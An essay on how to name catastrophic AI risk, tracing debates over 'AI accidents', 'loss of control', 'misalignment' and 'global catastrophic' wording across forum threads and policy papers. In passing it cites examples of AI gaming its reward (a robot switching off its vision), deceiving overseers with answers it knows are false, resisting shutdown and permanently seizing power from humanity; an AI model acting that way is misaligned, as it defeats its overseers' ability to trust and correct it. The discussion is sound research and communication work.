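# Naming AI Catastrophe: Terms That Convey Its Scale and the Risk of Sounding Like Science Fiction

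## Where the question comes from

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed name for the danger. Some speak of "AI risk" or "AI accidents", while others prefer "loss of control", "existential risk" or "extinction". Listeners may picture a small mishap if the name is mild, or think of a science fiction film and stop listening if it is strong.

A short exchange in October 2017 covered most of the problem. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Lee Sharkey (2017) urged people who work on AI safety to replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents" in many places, because he thought sceptics and newcomers would accept the idea more easily. By an AI accident he meant unintended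 harm caused by the poor design of an AI system. He set no upper limit on the harm, so the term covers both a self-driving car crash caused by a faulty algorithm and a "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine of enormous ability that pursues one trivial goal at the expense of everything else.

One commenter objected that "accidents" does not convey the scale of a possible disaster, and suggested "global catastrophic AI accidents" or "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system" instead. Sharkey replied that the second phrase seemed to him "especially facilitative of the science-fiction interpretation", but that he agreed with the rest.

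Sharkey had defined accidents to include those of any size, but he now granted that a listener would not gather this from the word. He and the commenter disagreed about a phrase, and both were guessing how strangers would hear it. Nothing in the exchange suggests that they disagreed about how bad things could get. Someone else in the thread proposed comparing "risk" with "accidents" in the next survey of AI researchers.

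### What a listener takes from a label

A label is a short name for a danger, and the content is the longer description or argument it stands for. People can agree on the content but disagree about the label, as Sharkey and his commenter did. They can also use the same label for different things, which is harder to notice. Another participant in the 2017 thread complained that "accidents" made the problem sound "too narrowly technical", a matter of bugs that better programming would fix. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, used "accident risk" for every scenario that didn't involve deliberate misuse.

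Framing means choosing words that emphasize some features of a subject and so influence how people judge it. Sharkey's examples come from politics. Two politicians could defend the same bill without saying anything false, but talking about "gun control" draws attention to a loss of liberty, while talking about "gun violence prevention" draws attention to security.

A listener can gather from the label alone how large an AI catastrophe is, how it comes about, who is to blame for it, and what kind of person is speaking.

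The commenter felt that "AI accidents" didn't convey scale. Listeners therefore imagine something the size of the accidents they already know. A participant in the thread wrote that the phrase made them think of robots crashing into things, and reckoned that 90% of robotics work could pass as AI accident prevention on that reading. Sharkey thought few people would make this mistake, but admitted that he was "probably invested in that direction".

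The word "accident" also suggests that something has stopped working as it normally does, as when brakes fail or a bridge gives way. One critic in the thread thought this got the worry backwards. In the critic's view, the danger lies in systems that are destructive when they work normally, because nobody knows how to write instructions that would turn out well if a very capable machine followed them to the letter. Sharkey's definition can cover this case, since such instructions are a form of poor design, but a listener who has heard only the term doesn't yet know the definition.

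Whom people blame depends loosely on the mechanism a term implies. People tend to be lenient about an accident because nobody wanted it, though an engineer might disagree, since someone is responsible for a poor design. Calling the system "hostile" makes the machine the culprit and draws attention away from the company that built it. "Loss of control" shifts attention to whoever was supposed to be in control.

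Listeners also judge the speaker. A public policy student commented under Sharkey's post that people usually gave "a funny look" at the mention of AI risks, and planned to try "AI accidents" on fellow students instead. Sharkey suspected that officials in strongly hierarchical organisations might keep quiet about existential risk for fear of ridicule. There is some experimental support for this kind of reluctance. Caviola (2024), in *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks*, described ten studies he ran with three colleagues, which found that people were reluctant to warn about improbable dangers that could kill millions because they could look bad if the disaster never came. The studies were about whether people warn at all, so applying them to word choice is an inference, but using a milder label is one obvious way for a nervous speaker to lower the risk of looking bad.

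### The terms behind the labels

The phrases from 2017 draw on a small stock of technical terms, and some of these are looser than they sound.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users meant it to have. One of Sharkey's examples of an accident is a housekeeping robot that is told "Cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat. The robot is misaligned, but its owner can still switch it off. The term describes a system's goals and doesn't indicate how large the harm is.

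Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Writers roughly agree on this but disagree about how bad the situation must be before the term applies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment as one of several possible sources, along with deception and self-replication. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition. Its 2026 edition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it confines the term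 to the gravest cases.

Others use "loss of control" even more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, points out that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control event. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the study called the term "poorly defined to date". In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research addresses this range of meanings by dividing loss of control into degrees. It reserves "strict" loss of control for human extinction and uses "bounded" loss of control for lesser events that could still do significant damage to US homeland security.

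*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause people to lose control even if no AI gained it, whereas films usually show the machine taking over. The paper adds that misalignment, which writers often mention alongside loss of control, is only one of many possible causes.

The remaining two terms concern size. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some writers attach numerical thresholds to "catastrophic", but the main difference is whether humanity can recover. A disaster that killed a large part of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

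### Where the two phrases fail

With these terms in hand it is possible to see what the commenter's suggestions gain and what they give up.

"Global catastrophic AI accidents" conveys that the harm would be worldwide and unintended, but it still misleadingly suggests a one-off malfunction. Sharkey liked "accidents" because a sceptic could agree to prevent them without first accepting a claim about the end of the world. The bigger problem for the speaker is that "global catastrophic" brings much of that claim back to the start of the conversation. The phrase also doesn't convey that the harm would be permanent, which is what many people who fear AI want most to convey.

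The other suggestion, "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system", does convey permanence, but it leaves the scale open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that scenarios in which people can never regain control would vary in severity and would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* also treats severity and duration separately. The phrase sounds enormous mainly because of the word "hostile", but taken literally it could describe a malicious program that nobody manages to remove from a few thousand computers.

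That word also causes the problem. Sharkey's central point was that the danger comes from a very capable machine with a badly designed objective, not from malice. People who expect the worst from AI often make the same point. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that compares superintelligent AI with historical cases of a stronger party displacing a weaker one, holds that human preferences could cease to matter "not because the system is hostile" but because people would no longer have the power to enforce them. The commenter's phrase therefore gives an impression of scale but misdescribes the mechanism, and it shifts the blame from the designers to the machine. It also implies that somebody had a hostile AI under control to begin with, which itself sounds like science fiction.

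Removing "hostile" would help with all of this, but the remaining phrase, "permanent loss of control of an AI system", would not convey the scale of the catastrophe, which was the original complaint.

One participant in the thread proposed a different name, "Artificial Intelligence Motivation", arguing that people already understand why a badly motivated person is dangerous, and that researchers with no interest in the problem would find the name hard to adopt for their own work. Sharkey disliked it because it risked anthropomorphism, treating a machine as though it had a human mind. The name would have explained the mechanism better than "accidents" does, but it would also have revived the association with film robots.

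### Who is listening

A label has to suit its audience, and people who argue about names often have different audiences in mind. The most important audiences are AI researchers, officials and the general public.

AI researchers are unlikely to find the word "accidents" strange, but they already use it for something else. When the idea of a survey came up in 2017, one commenter warned that researchers might respond warmly to "preventing AI accidents" while thinking of safer self-driving cars. Their response would look like agreement, but the argument about far more capable systems would still have to be made. For this audience, a vague label may do more harm than an alarming one.

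Officials need terms they can repeat in a meeting, but how acceptable a term is can change quickly. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recalls that the British government held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 and that its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called an "AI Action Summit". There the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She lists several possible causes, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition. It is hard to blame the label for much of the change.

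The stronger words are rare in documents written for this audience. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that calls for more advocacy, reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a forum on AI governance, mentions "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mention existential risks. The essay treats these figures as a sign of low awareness. They may be, but some organisations may have considered the danger and chosen a calmer term. The same essay complains that many organisations censor themselves.

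"Loss of control" has fared much better. By November 2025, according to Apollo Research, it had appeared in California's Senate Bill 53, in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in the EU code, and in the safety policies of some leading AI companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international document, gives "Loss-of-control risk assessment" its own heading. The term leaves out "permanent" and "hostile" from the longer phrase that Sharkey thought would sound like science fiction. Its vagueness has probably helped, because an official can endorse work on loss of control while picturing anything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction.

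Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years in which researchers, executives and policymakers discussed AI safety largely in private and deliberately left the public out. Much of the vocabulary therefore developed among people who did not need to explain it to outsiders. PauseAI, by contrast, campaigns among ordinary citizens. Its *Communication Strategy* warns volunteers that the scenario is so extreme that a gut response is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". It advises them to cite experts and use simple language, partly because many of the people they want to reach are not native English speakers. "Global catastrophic AI accidents" would be a poor choice for such readers, even if it suits a policy paper.

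It is less clear that the public needs to hear about the largest possible disaster to be persuaded. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a writer who says they are still early in their path into AI safety, suggests that much outreach so far has centred on catastrophe, loss of control and extinction. It also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed the development of AI capabilities. The question combined safety with data security, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of them had a worldwide disaster in mind.

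The public also contains several audiences. *Messages, frames and messengers* takes climate campaigning as a model, particularly Britain Talks Climate, a project that divides the British public into seven groups by their values and identifies what moves each group and which messengers it trusts. The paper argues that AI safety has no shared body of evidence of that kind, and that the people trying to explain the technology to the public are "largely guessing".

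## Calling the danger an accident

Sharkey wanted to replace the term "AI risk" with "AI accidents". He thought the people most worried about AI used "AI risk" inconsistently, to mean several different things, and that this caused some of their disagreement with sceptics.

### Three meanings of "AI risk"

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Sharkey listed three uses of the term "AI risk". "An AI risk" is one particular danger, such as an accident, deliberate misuse, or harm from AI that works as its makers intended, like mass unemployment caused by automation. "AI risk" without the article means danger from AI in general, whatever its source. Many people also use "AI risk" to mean only the risk of a catastrophic AI accident, which Sharkey called inaccurate because it gives the name of the whole category to one member.

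He found examples from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, from Open Philanthropy and from several other organisations, although accurate uses were more common. He could see why people use the phrase loosely, since it is short and someone who believes that nearly all the danger lies in catastrophic accidents loses little by doing so.

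The term "AI risk" can cause confusion between people who disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A researcher who worries about biased software and unsafe self-driving cars, but thinks it far too early to worry about superintelligence, might say that "AI risk" doesn't concern her because she takes the term to mean superintelligence. An onlooker could then conclude that she and the safety researchers disagree about whether AI is dangerous, when they disagree only about the largest accidents. Sharkey thought this confusion helped produce a run of articles between 2015 and 2017 saying that people like him had picked the wrong risk. It also made safety research seem to matter only to those who expect superintelligence, although he believed the research would reduce accidents of every size.

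Part of the commenter's complaint was that "accidents" didn't convey the scale of a disaster. A general phrase leaves listeners to supply their own example, and Sharkey expected many of them to think of the most sensational one they knew. Sharkey wanted a term that could include the largest disaster without bringing it to mind first, so the complaint was about something close to the purpose of the change.

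### From a car crash upwards

He took his definition from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They say accidents happen when designers give a system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns, or make some other error in building it. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess.

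The earliest description Sharkey could find of misaligned AI as an accident was from 1984, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that people who leave the choice of means to their servants expose themselves to "accidents and incidents". The warning appeared in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction novel *True Names*, a slightly awkward source for a term meant to keep science fiction out of the conversation. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price quoted the investor Jaan Tallinn as saying that, in pessimistic moments, he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

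Sharkey added a continuous scale for accidents of all sizes. Near the bottom are past events such as car crashes caused by faulty software, courtroom algorithms that learned racial bias, and the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Further up are accidents that people can easily imagine, such as the robot that cooks the cat, and then an AI that stirs up war to raise profits. The paperclip maximiser is at the top. A newcomer can start with an event from the news and move up through examples that are each only slightly harder to believe than the last. Sharkey thought this would make the top of the scale feel more tangible than the phrase "existential risk" does.

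Sharkey expected the scale to help with three kinds of listener. Sceptics could agree that accidents are worth preventing and dispute only how far up the scale to worry. Newcomers would learn from the word "accident" that nobody, including the machine, needs to mean any harm. In government offices, an agenda item on "AI accidents" would include the largest ones by default, and somebody would have to argue for leaving them out. He described this as making the subject "opt-out" instead of "opt in".

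The claim about policy meetings seems the weakest of these. It holds only if people at the meeting understand "accidents" to include enormous ones. Given what Sharkey had conceded about scale, they may not. In that case, the meeting would discuss car crashes by default, and somebody would still have to raise extinction.

Sharkey also hoped to influence engineers. They speak of car accidents and bridge collapses, the events they are supposed to prevent, rather than "car risk" or "bridge risk", which could cover anything from air pollution to ferries losing business. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Sharkey thought a clear class of events to avoid would help AI researchers think of safety in the same way.

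His proposal was more modest than a ban. He accepted that some catastrophic risks from AI aren't accidents, and he wanted to keep "AI risk" for the general sense.

Sharkey's aim is in some tension with that of the paper he drew on. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents partly to leave out extreme scenarios. They acknowledged that public discussion of accidents had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, but they thought the subject could be discussed productively without these, and that invoking them tended to produce imprecise speculation. Sharkey used their definition to direct people back to the extreme scenarios. The two aims are compatible, since Amodei and colleagues also expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI improved, but a researcher who had liked the 2016 paper for its modesty might still feel misled.

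### Agreement on small harms

One of Sharkey's critics said the term would mislead people. He predicted that it would end in a "motte-and-bailey", an argument in which the speaker makes an ambitious claim but retreats to a modest one whenever somebody attacks it. Here the modest claim is that people should prevent AI accidents, and the ambitious one is the whole case about superintelligence made by MIRI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The critic thought that people who adopted the new term would get fewer funny looks, but only by muddling the issues.

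The best answer in the original post is that people can agree about small accidents without agreeing about large ones. If a sceptic supports research because it prevents car crashes, and it does, nobody has tricked her, even if her colleague supports it for fear of something worse. The answer fails if she votes for funding to prevent crashes and the money goes to theoretical work that only makes sense if superintelligence is coming.

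The objection depends partly on whether the research that prevents small accidents also prevents large ones, a technical question that no choice of words can settle. Sharkey assumed that it largely does. The participant who thought of robots crashing into things suspected that making today's AI safe might not help much with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and wanted to keep the two fields distinguishable. He asked what a student who signed up for a class on AI safety should expect, and how the next generation would find the papers worth reading. Sharkey replied that two ideas stay separate even when one word covers both. He added that because funders dislike AGI safety, it would probably receive more money as part of a larger field than under its own name. That is a sensible fundraising argument, but it comes close to admitting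 what the motte-and-bailey critic had alleged.

The thread also covered dilution and the euphemism treadmill. Sharkey thought the treadmill was plausible but didn't consider it a reason to give up on a better term.

### Accidents in systems that work

Sharkey asked the critic who thought "accident" got the worry backwards if he had read the post as saying that a bug-free AI would be safe. The critic said he hadn't, and that his complaint was about the impression the word gives.

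Sharkey had good support on the substance. The first class of accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is one in which the designer has written down the wrong objective, so harm follows without any malfunction, even if the system learns perfectly from unlimited data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), published nine years after Sharkey's post, takes the same position. Its section "Accidental Catastrophe" explains that "accidental" refers to unintended harm, and that a system can carry out its task effectively while producing results its designers tried to avoid. The need for this explanation suggests that readers would otherwise assume a malfunction, which was the critic's point.

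Researchers who study industrial disasters use "accident" in a sense that would have suited Sharkey better. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen sooner or later in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Viewpoint* that AI systems are already very complex and will increasingly interact directly with one another, so a normal accident is only a matter of time. Such accidents result from the system's ordinary operation. But Perrow had to add "normal" to convey this, and the phrase is striking because most people think of accidents as abnormal.

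### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts have tended to sort the dangers of AI into accidents and deliberate misuse. In February 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published on the law and national security site Lawfare, proposed adding a third category, structure. The summary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives the example of nuclear deterrence, where AI might unsettle the balance between nuclear powers even if every system worked as designed and nobody used one maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how a technology changes the situation around it, for instance whether it makes attack harder to tell from defence, or makes competition look like a race with one winner. They offered these questions as a complement to the older categories.

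In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that neither word describes most of the existential risk from AI, which he considered structural, as with climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm would fall on others, and he considered this the default for any such technology without regulation. He objected that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, when the people responsible should have known better and some of them did. He also thought "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept a little existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He asked others to stop drawing the distinction without caveats, and later clarified that he minded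 the words less than the practice of treating them as the only two options.

The post drew 41 comments on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the argument about AI safety. Rob Bensinger defended the distinction there. In his view, it simply depends on whether the developers intended the terrible thing the AI did. He allowed that the words might not be ideal, but said the two ideas are very natural. He also addressed mixed cases. If someone builds an AI to make himself dictator and then can't control it, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what the builder wanted no longer matters once he can't get it, and events will unfold much as they would in any other accident.

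Krueger asked what Bensinger meant by "intend". A developer might seek an outcome, or might only foresee it as a likely result of their work. "A known side-effect is not an accident", Krueger wrote elsewhere in the thread. This seems to be their real disagreement. Bensinger classifies disasters by what the developers were aiming at, so a company that knowingly runs a 5% risk of catastrophe for profit, and then causes one, has had an accident. Krueger also cares about what the developers knew, and would say that the company gambled. The AI does the same thing under either description, so a researcher who wants to understand the machine can use Bensinger's test, but someone drafting a law would need to know that the company took the risk knowingly.

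Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more practical reason for keeping a distinction of this kind. When he tells people that an AI might kill everyone, they assume he means that somebody will order it to, even after he has denied this 25 times, by his count. They find a bad person with a powerful weapon realistic but think a machine that kills everyone against its makers' wishes is science fiction. Byrnes wanted a word to tell these apart, and asked what Krueger would suggest. Krueger generally recommended spelling things out. He also thought that unless the speaker brings up structural risk, listeners will take the worry to be either the film plot in which an AI wakes up and goes rogue or a dull engineering problem about reliability.

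By the end, Byrnes agreed that "accident versus misuse" was a poor way to divide up existential risk, though he kept using "accident" himself. In his example of a catastrophe that fits neither category, two countries go to war, each tells its AGI to help it win, and the AGIs together kill everyone. The generals meant the AGIs to kill people, but not everyone, and Byrnes didn't want to call either side's conduct misuse.

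The definition may also narrow what people look at. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of their problems, matches each with a real case, and focuses on the parts of the case that such frameworks don't adequately address. An investigator who starts from the design process will mostly find design errors, and may never discover that a deadline caused them.

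### Who gets the blame

Krueger claimed that calling something an accident absolves the people who built it. Many replies disputed this by pointing to how people use the word in other industries.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought that when a product on the market fails, "accident" makes people ask why the maker didn't deal with the problem, while "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. John Wentworth said he associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Another commenter noted that in aviation every unplanned loss is an accident, and that aircraft makers take the risk very seriously. Krueger thought Shah had a good point, but worried that if people blamed the makers, they would ask only for more careful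 developers and overlook the incentives that push every developer towards less care.

A commenter named Olivier Coutu supported Krueger's side with an example from road safety, reporting that people in that field were abandoning "accident". The word suggests that the driver didn't do it on purpose, didn't see it coming and shouldn't be blamed, as when a child breaks a vase. Another commenter said that some car insurers use "collision" for a similar reason. Byrnes answered with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. President Carter's commission had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes thought the child with the vase was claiming only that he hadn't meant to break it. A parent who replies "you should have been more careful" accepts that claim and still blames him. Coutu had linked to a Forbes article saying that the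 word implies no one is to blame for a crash. Byrnes conceded that this supported Coutu, but said he gave more weight to his own experience than to one sentence.

By the end, Coutu and Byrnes roughly agreed on where they differed. Both thought "accident" implies that nobody intended the harm. Coutu thought this reduces the blame, while Byrnes thought it reduces the blame by less, or not always.

The examples suggest that where investigators routinely look into every loss, as in aviation and nuclear power, people are used to hearing "accident" and then learning whose fault it was. Private drivers seldom face such an inquiry, so the word may be the last thing anyone says about a crash. If that is right, the effect of "AI accident" on blame will depend a good deal on whether AI accidents are investigated. However, all of this rests on the commenters' own sense of English, and none of them measured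 how other people hear the word.

Other words have their own drawbacks. When someone in the thread proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence", Bensinger objected that an AI researcher would check whether he felt reckless at work, find that he didn't, and conclude that the problem was other people's. He preferred "accident" because it was vaguer, and he saw little danger that it would excuse developers. But it bothered him that the word sounds too minor for destroying a universe, since people also use it for breaking a plate. The same complaint about scale had been made in 2017.

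### Accidents with heavy machinery

Later in 2023, a LessWrong post, *Proposal*, also recommended "accident risk", apparently independently of Sharkey's version. It proposed describing the danger from misaligned AI like an industrial accident, specifically one involving heavy machinery. The term would supplement "existential risk" and would be most useful when a listener had misuse in mind.

The post makes its case through two invented conversations. In one, Bob tells Alice that he worries about existential risk from AI, and she keeps asking whether he means misuse. He compares it to the old fear that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, then to some technical theory, and she is lost. She puts her chance of ever looking into his arguments at about 10%. In the other conversation, Bob says "accident risk". Alice thinks of car crashes and factories and asks whether more laboratory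 testing would help. When he explains that the damage could reach far beyond the laboratory, she thinks of biohazards and nuclear tests, and her chance of reading further rises to about 30%. Both figures are made up and reflect what the author hoped for. In the second conversation, Bob does find a way to convey scale by letting Alice start from an ordinary accident and correcting her sense of its size over the next two exchanges, but a speaker with only a headline has no chance to make that correction.

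Unlike Sharkey's scale, the machinery comparison carries expectations about how people ought to behave. The author points out that with heavy machinery, nobody accepts an expert's brilliant plan or the maker's good intentions as a sufficient guarantee, and nobody argues that safety must wait because workers in China might be losing limbs too. Outside specialists in risk management have to be involved. This partly answers Krueger's complaint, since factory safety has long depended on rules and inspection as well as individual care. The author also thought that talking about machinery would discourage people from projecting human desires onto an AI.

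One commenter rejected the comparison with machinery entirely. The commenter granted that the trouble might begin with an accident or foolish greed, but argued that humanity would then be doomed because it faced a vastly powerful alien mind with reasons to destroy it. "To me, that sounds like war", the commenter wrote, and compared AI developers to cultists who summon a demon in the hope of getting rich. A lathe can take off a worker's hand, but it doesn't resist being switched off. If the worst fears about AI are right, the machinery comparison leaves out the resistance that makes the danger so hard to deal with. But the commenter's talk of demons shows how quickly describing that resistance can lead to supernatural language.

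Another commenter's position seems the most reasonable. He agreed that "accident" wrongly implies a departure from a safe default path, but thought it was still the best idea most people already had for an AI that does terrible things despite its makers' efforts. He would use the word to start a conversation with the public even if the technical details were wrong.

### The word in policy and research papers

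Policy writers took up the term. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, opens by warning that machine learning is fragile: even the most advanced systems can fail unpredictably and may cripple whatever they are part of, including cars, planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons. Arnold and Toner expect the human, economic and political harm to keep growing. An official can take all of this seriously without any view on superintelligence, as Sharkey had hoped. But the accidents in that opening happen because technology breaks down, which is the picture the critic of 2017 had warned about. A reader who started there would still have to learn that a machine can also do harm by succeeding.

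Google DeepMind's usage has moved further from Sharkey's. In 2017 a participant in his thread noticed that the company's ethics pages divided AI risk into misuse and "unintended consequences", a category about as broad as Sharkey's "accidents". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Its lead author is the same Rohin Shah who had cited Boeing. The plan splits up the unintended consequences and has four areas of risk, none of them called accidents.

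| Area | What happens, according to Shah and colleagues | Is it an accident in Sharkey's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI system do harm, against the developer's wishes | No |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | Yes |
| Structural risks | Harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault | Sometimes |

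Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout by overloading the line. Their example of misalignment is a system that satisfies its human overseers with confident answers it knows are false. Sharkey would have put both on his scale of accidents. The Flash Crash, which he also put there, looks more like a structural risk, since many trading programs were reacting to one another.

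Shah and colleagues classify risks by the remedy they call for. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the plan apart from a few recommendations, such as releasing systems in stages. Against misalignment, they propose monitoring the AI and limiting its access, as a security team would with an employee it didn't trust. This difference in remedies counts against the idea of a single continuous scale. An official who thinks of AI catastrophe as a very large accident will naturally turn to testing and staged release, which on DeepMind's account are measures against mistakes, the less dangerous kind of risk.

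The line between the halves is not sharp. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap, and they use "know" loosely enough to include a bias the system has absorbed like an instinct. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision could fall into either half, depending on what we would say it knows.

"Misalignment" has also replaced "accident" elsewhere as the counterpart to "misuse". *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that does what its users want will do so for malicious users as well. That argument would have been awkward to state with the older pair of terms, because preventing accidents doesn't sound like something that could help malicious users.

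The change has a drawback for anyone who shared Sharkey's worry about newcomers. "Misalignment" is jargon that needs explaining, and DeepMind's explanation can alarm people in the way he wanted to avoid. The diagram that introduces the four areas lists "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment. For a security engineer this is a practical instruction about how much to trust the system, but a reader from outside the field is likely to take it as a description of a hostile machine.

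## Putting the size of the disaster into the name

The commenter who answered Sharkey in 2017 was willing to keep Sharkey's word "accidents" but wanted to expand it to "global catastrophic AI accidents". Of all the attempts to make the name match the danger, this one changes the least. It still implies that a disaster can happen without anyone meaning harm.

There is a good case for the phrase. Someone who hears "AI accidents" has to guess whether the speaker is worried about damaged robots or the end of civilisation. The adjectives remove much of that guesswork, provided that listeners respond to words about scale at all. The phrase should also work better in the policy meetings Sharkey had in mind, because discussion of an agenda item with that title can't easily drift to self-driving cars.

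The adjectives also partly address the motte-and-bailey charge, since a speaker who says "global catastrophic" at the outset has made the ambitious claim openly, and doubters can object straight away. But the speaker gives up the easy agreement that Sharkey hoped to get from sceptics. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much listeners learn from the extra words.

### Word by word

The word "global" rules out the car crash, the racist courtroom algorithm and the robot that cooks the cat. But it describes how far the harm spreads, not how bad it is. A faulty update that froze computers on every continent for an afternoon would be global, and most people would soon forget it. The word also doesn't have to mean everywhere. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, would count a big enough disaster as global "even if some region of the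 world escaped unscathed".

"Catastrophic" has to convey the severity, but in ordinary use it describes events of widely varying severity. Engineers speak of the catastrophic failure of a single part. The word is almost routine for AI researchers, who use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean that a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

The word "AI" identifies the technology involved but not how large a part it must play, and policy writers have answered that question differently. The first version of the safety policy from Anthropic, an AI company, covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that this leaves out indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that ends in war, and harm from several models that are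 each safe alone. California's law on advanced AI requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. The commenter's phrase is compatible with any of these standards.

"Accidents" conveys that the harm is unintended, but adding "global catastrophic" doesn't fix the word's other problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes by which AI might cause human extinction. One covers accidents and deliberate misuse, and the other covers AI that pursues its own goals. A reader who learned the vocabulary from that paper would take "global catastrophic AI accidents" to exclude the paperclip maximiser, which Sharkey had put at the top of his scale. The plural is also slightly odd, because it suggests a type of event that happens from time to time, while the worst case could happen only once.

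Even after hearing all four words, the listener doesn't know whether people could recover. Specialists disagree about whether "catastrophic" includes disasters that rule out recovery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery and "existential" for those that don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, so human extinction counts as a catastrophe only in Chin's usage. A speaker who says "global catastrophic" and means extinction may therefore be misunderstood by listeners who follow Grey and Segerie's.

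The phrase "global catastrophic" also comes from a field where people normally expect recovery. In its writing on global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy guessed that civilisation would be significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a global catastrophe. It also thought extinction much less likely than lesser global catastrophes for every danger it knew of, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence". "Global catastrophic" therefore describes the likelier kind of disaster for pandemics and nuclear war, but it may not for AI. A listener who knows the term from biosecurity will assume that civilisation would probably recover, and the speaker may not share that assumption.

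"Catastrophic accident" also leaves unclear whether the victims die. The phrase makes most people think of deaths, but the existential outcomes that Grey and Segerie list include AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Billions of people might live through either of these, some of them comfortably. If the speaker fears one of these outcomes, the phrase conveys roughly how bad it would be but misleads people about what would happen.

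Length is another drawback. "Global catastrophic AI accidents" has eleven syllables, compared with five for "AI accidents" and three for "AI risk". People shorten long names, and specialists already write "GCR" for "global catastrophic risk", which, like "x-risk", conveys no size to an outsider. A journalist writing a headline would probably cut the adjectives and print "AI accidents", which again leaves out the scale of the disaster. The long form is safest in the title of a report or the first line of a definition, where there is less pressure to shorten it.

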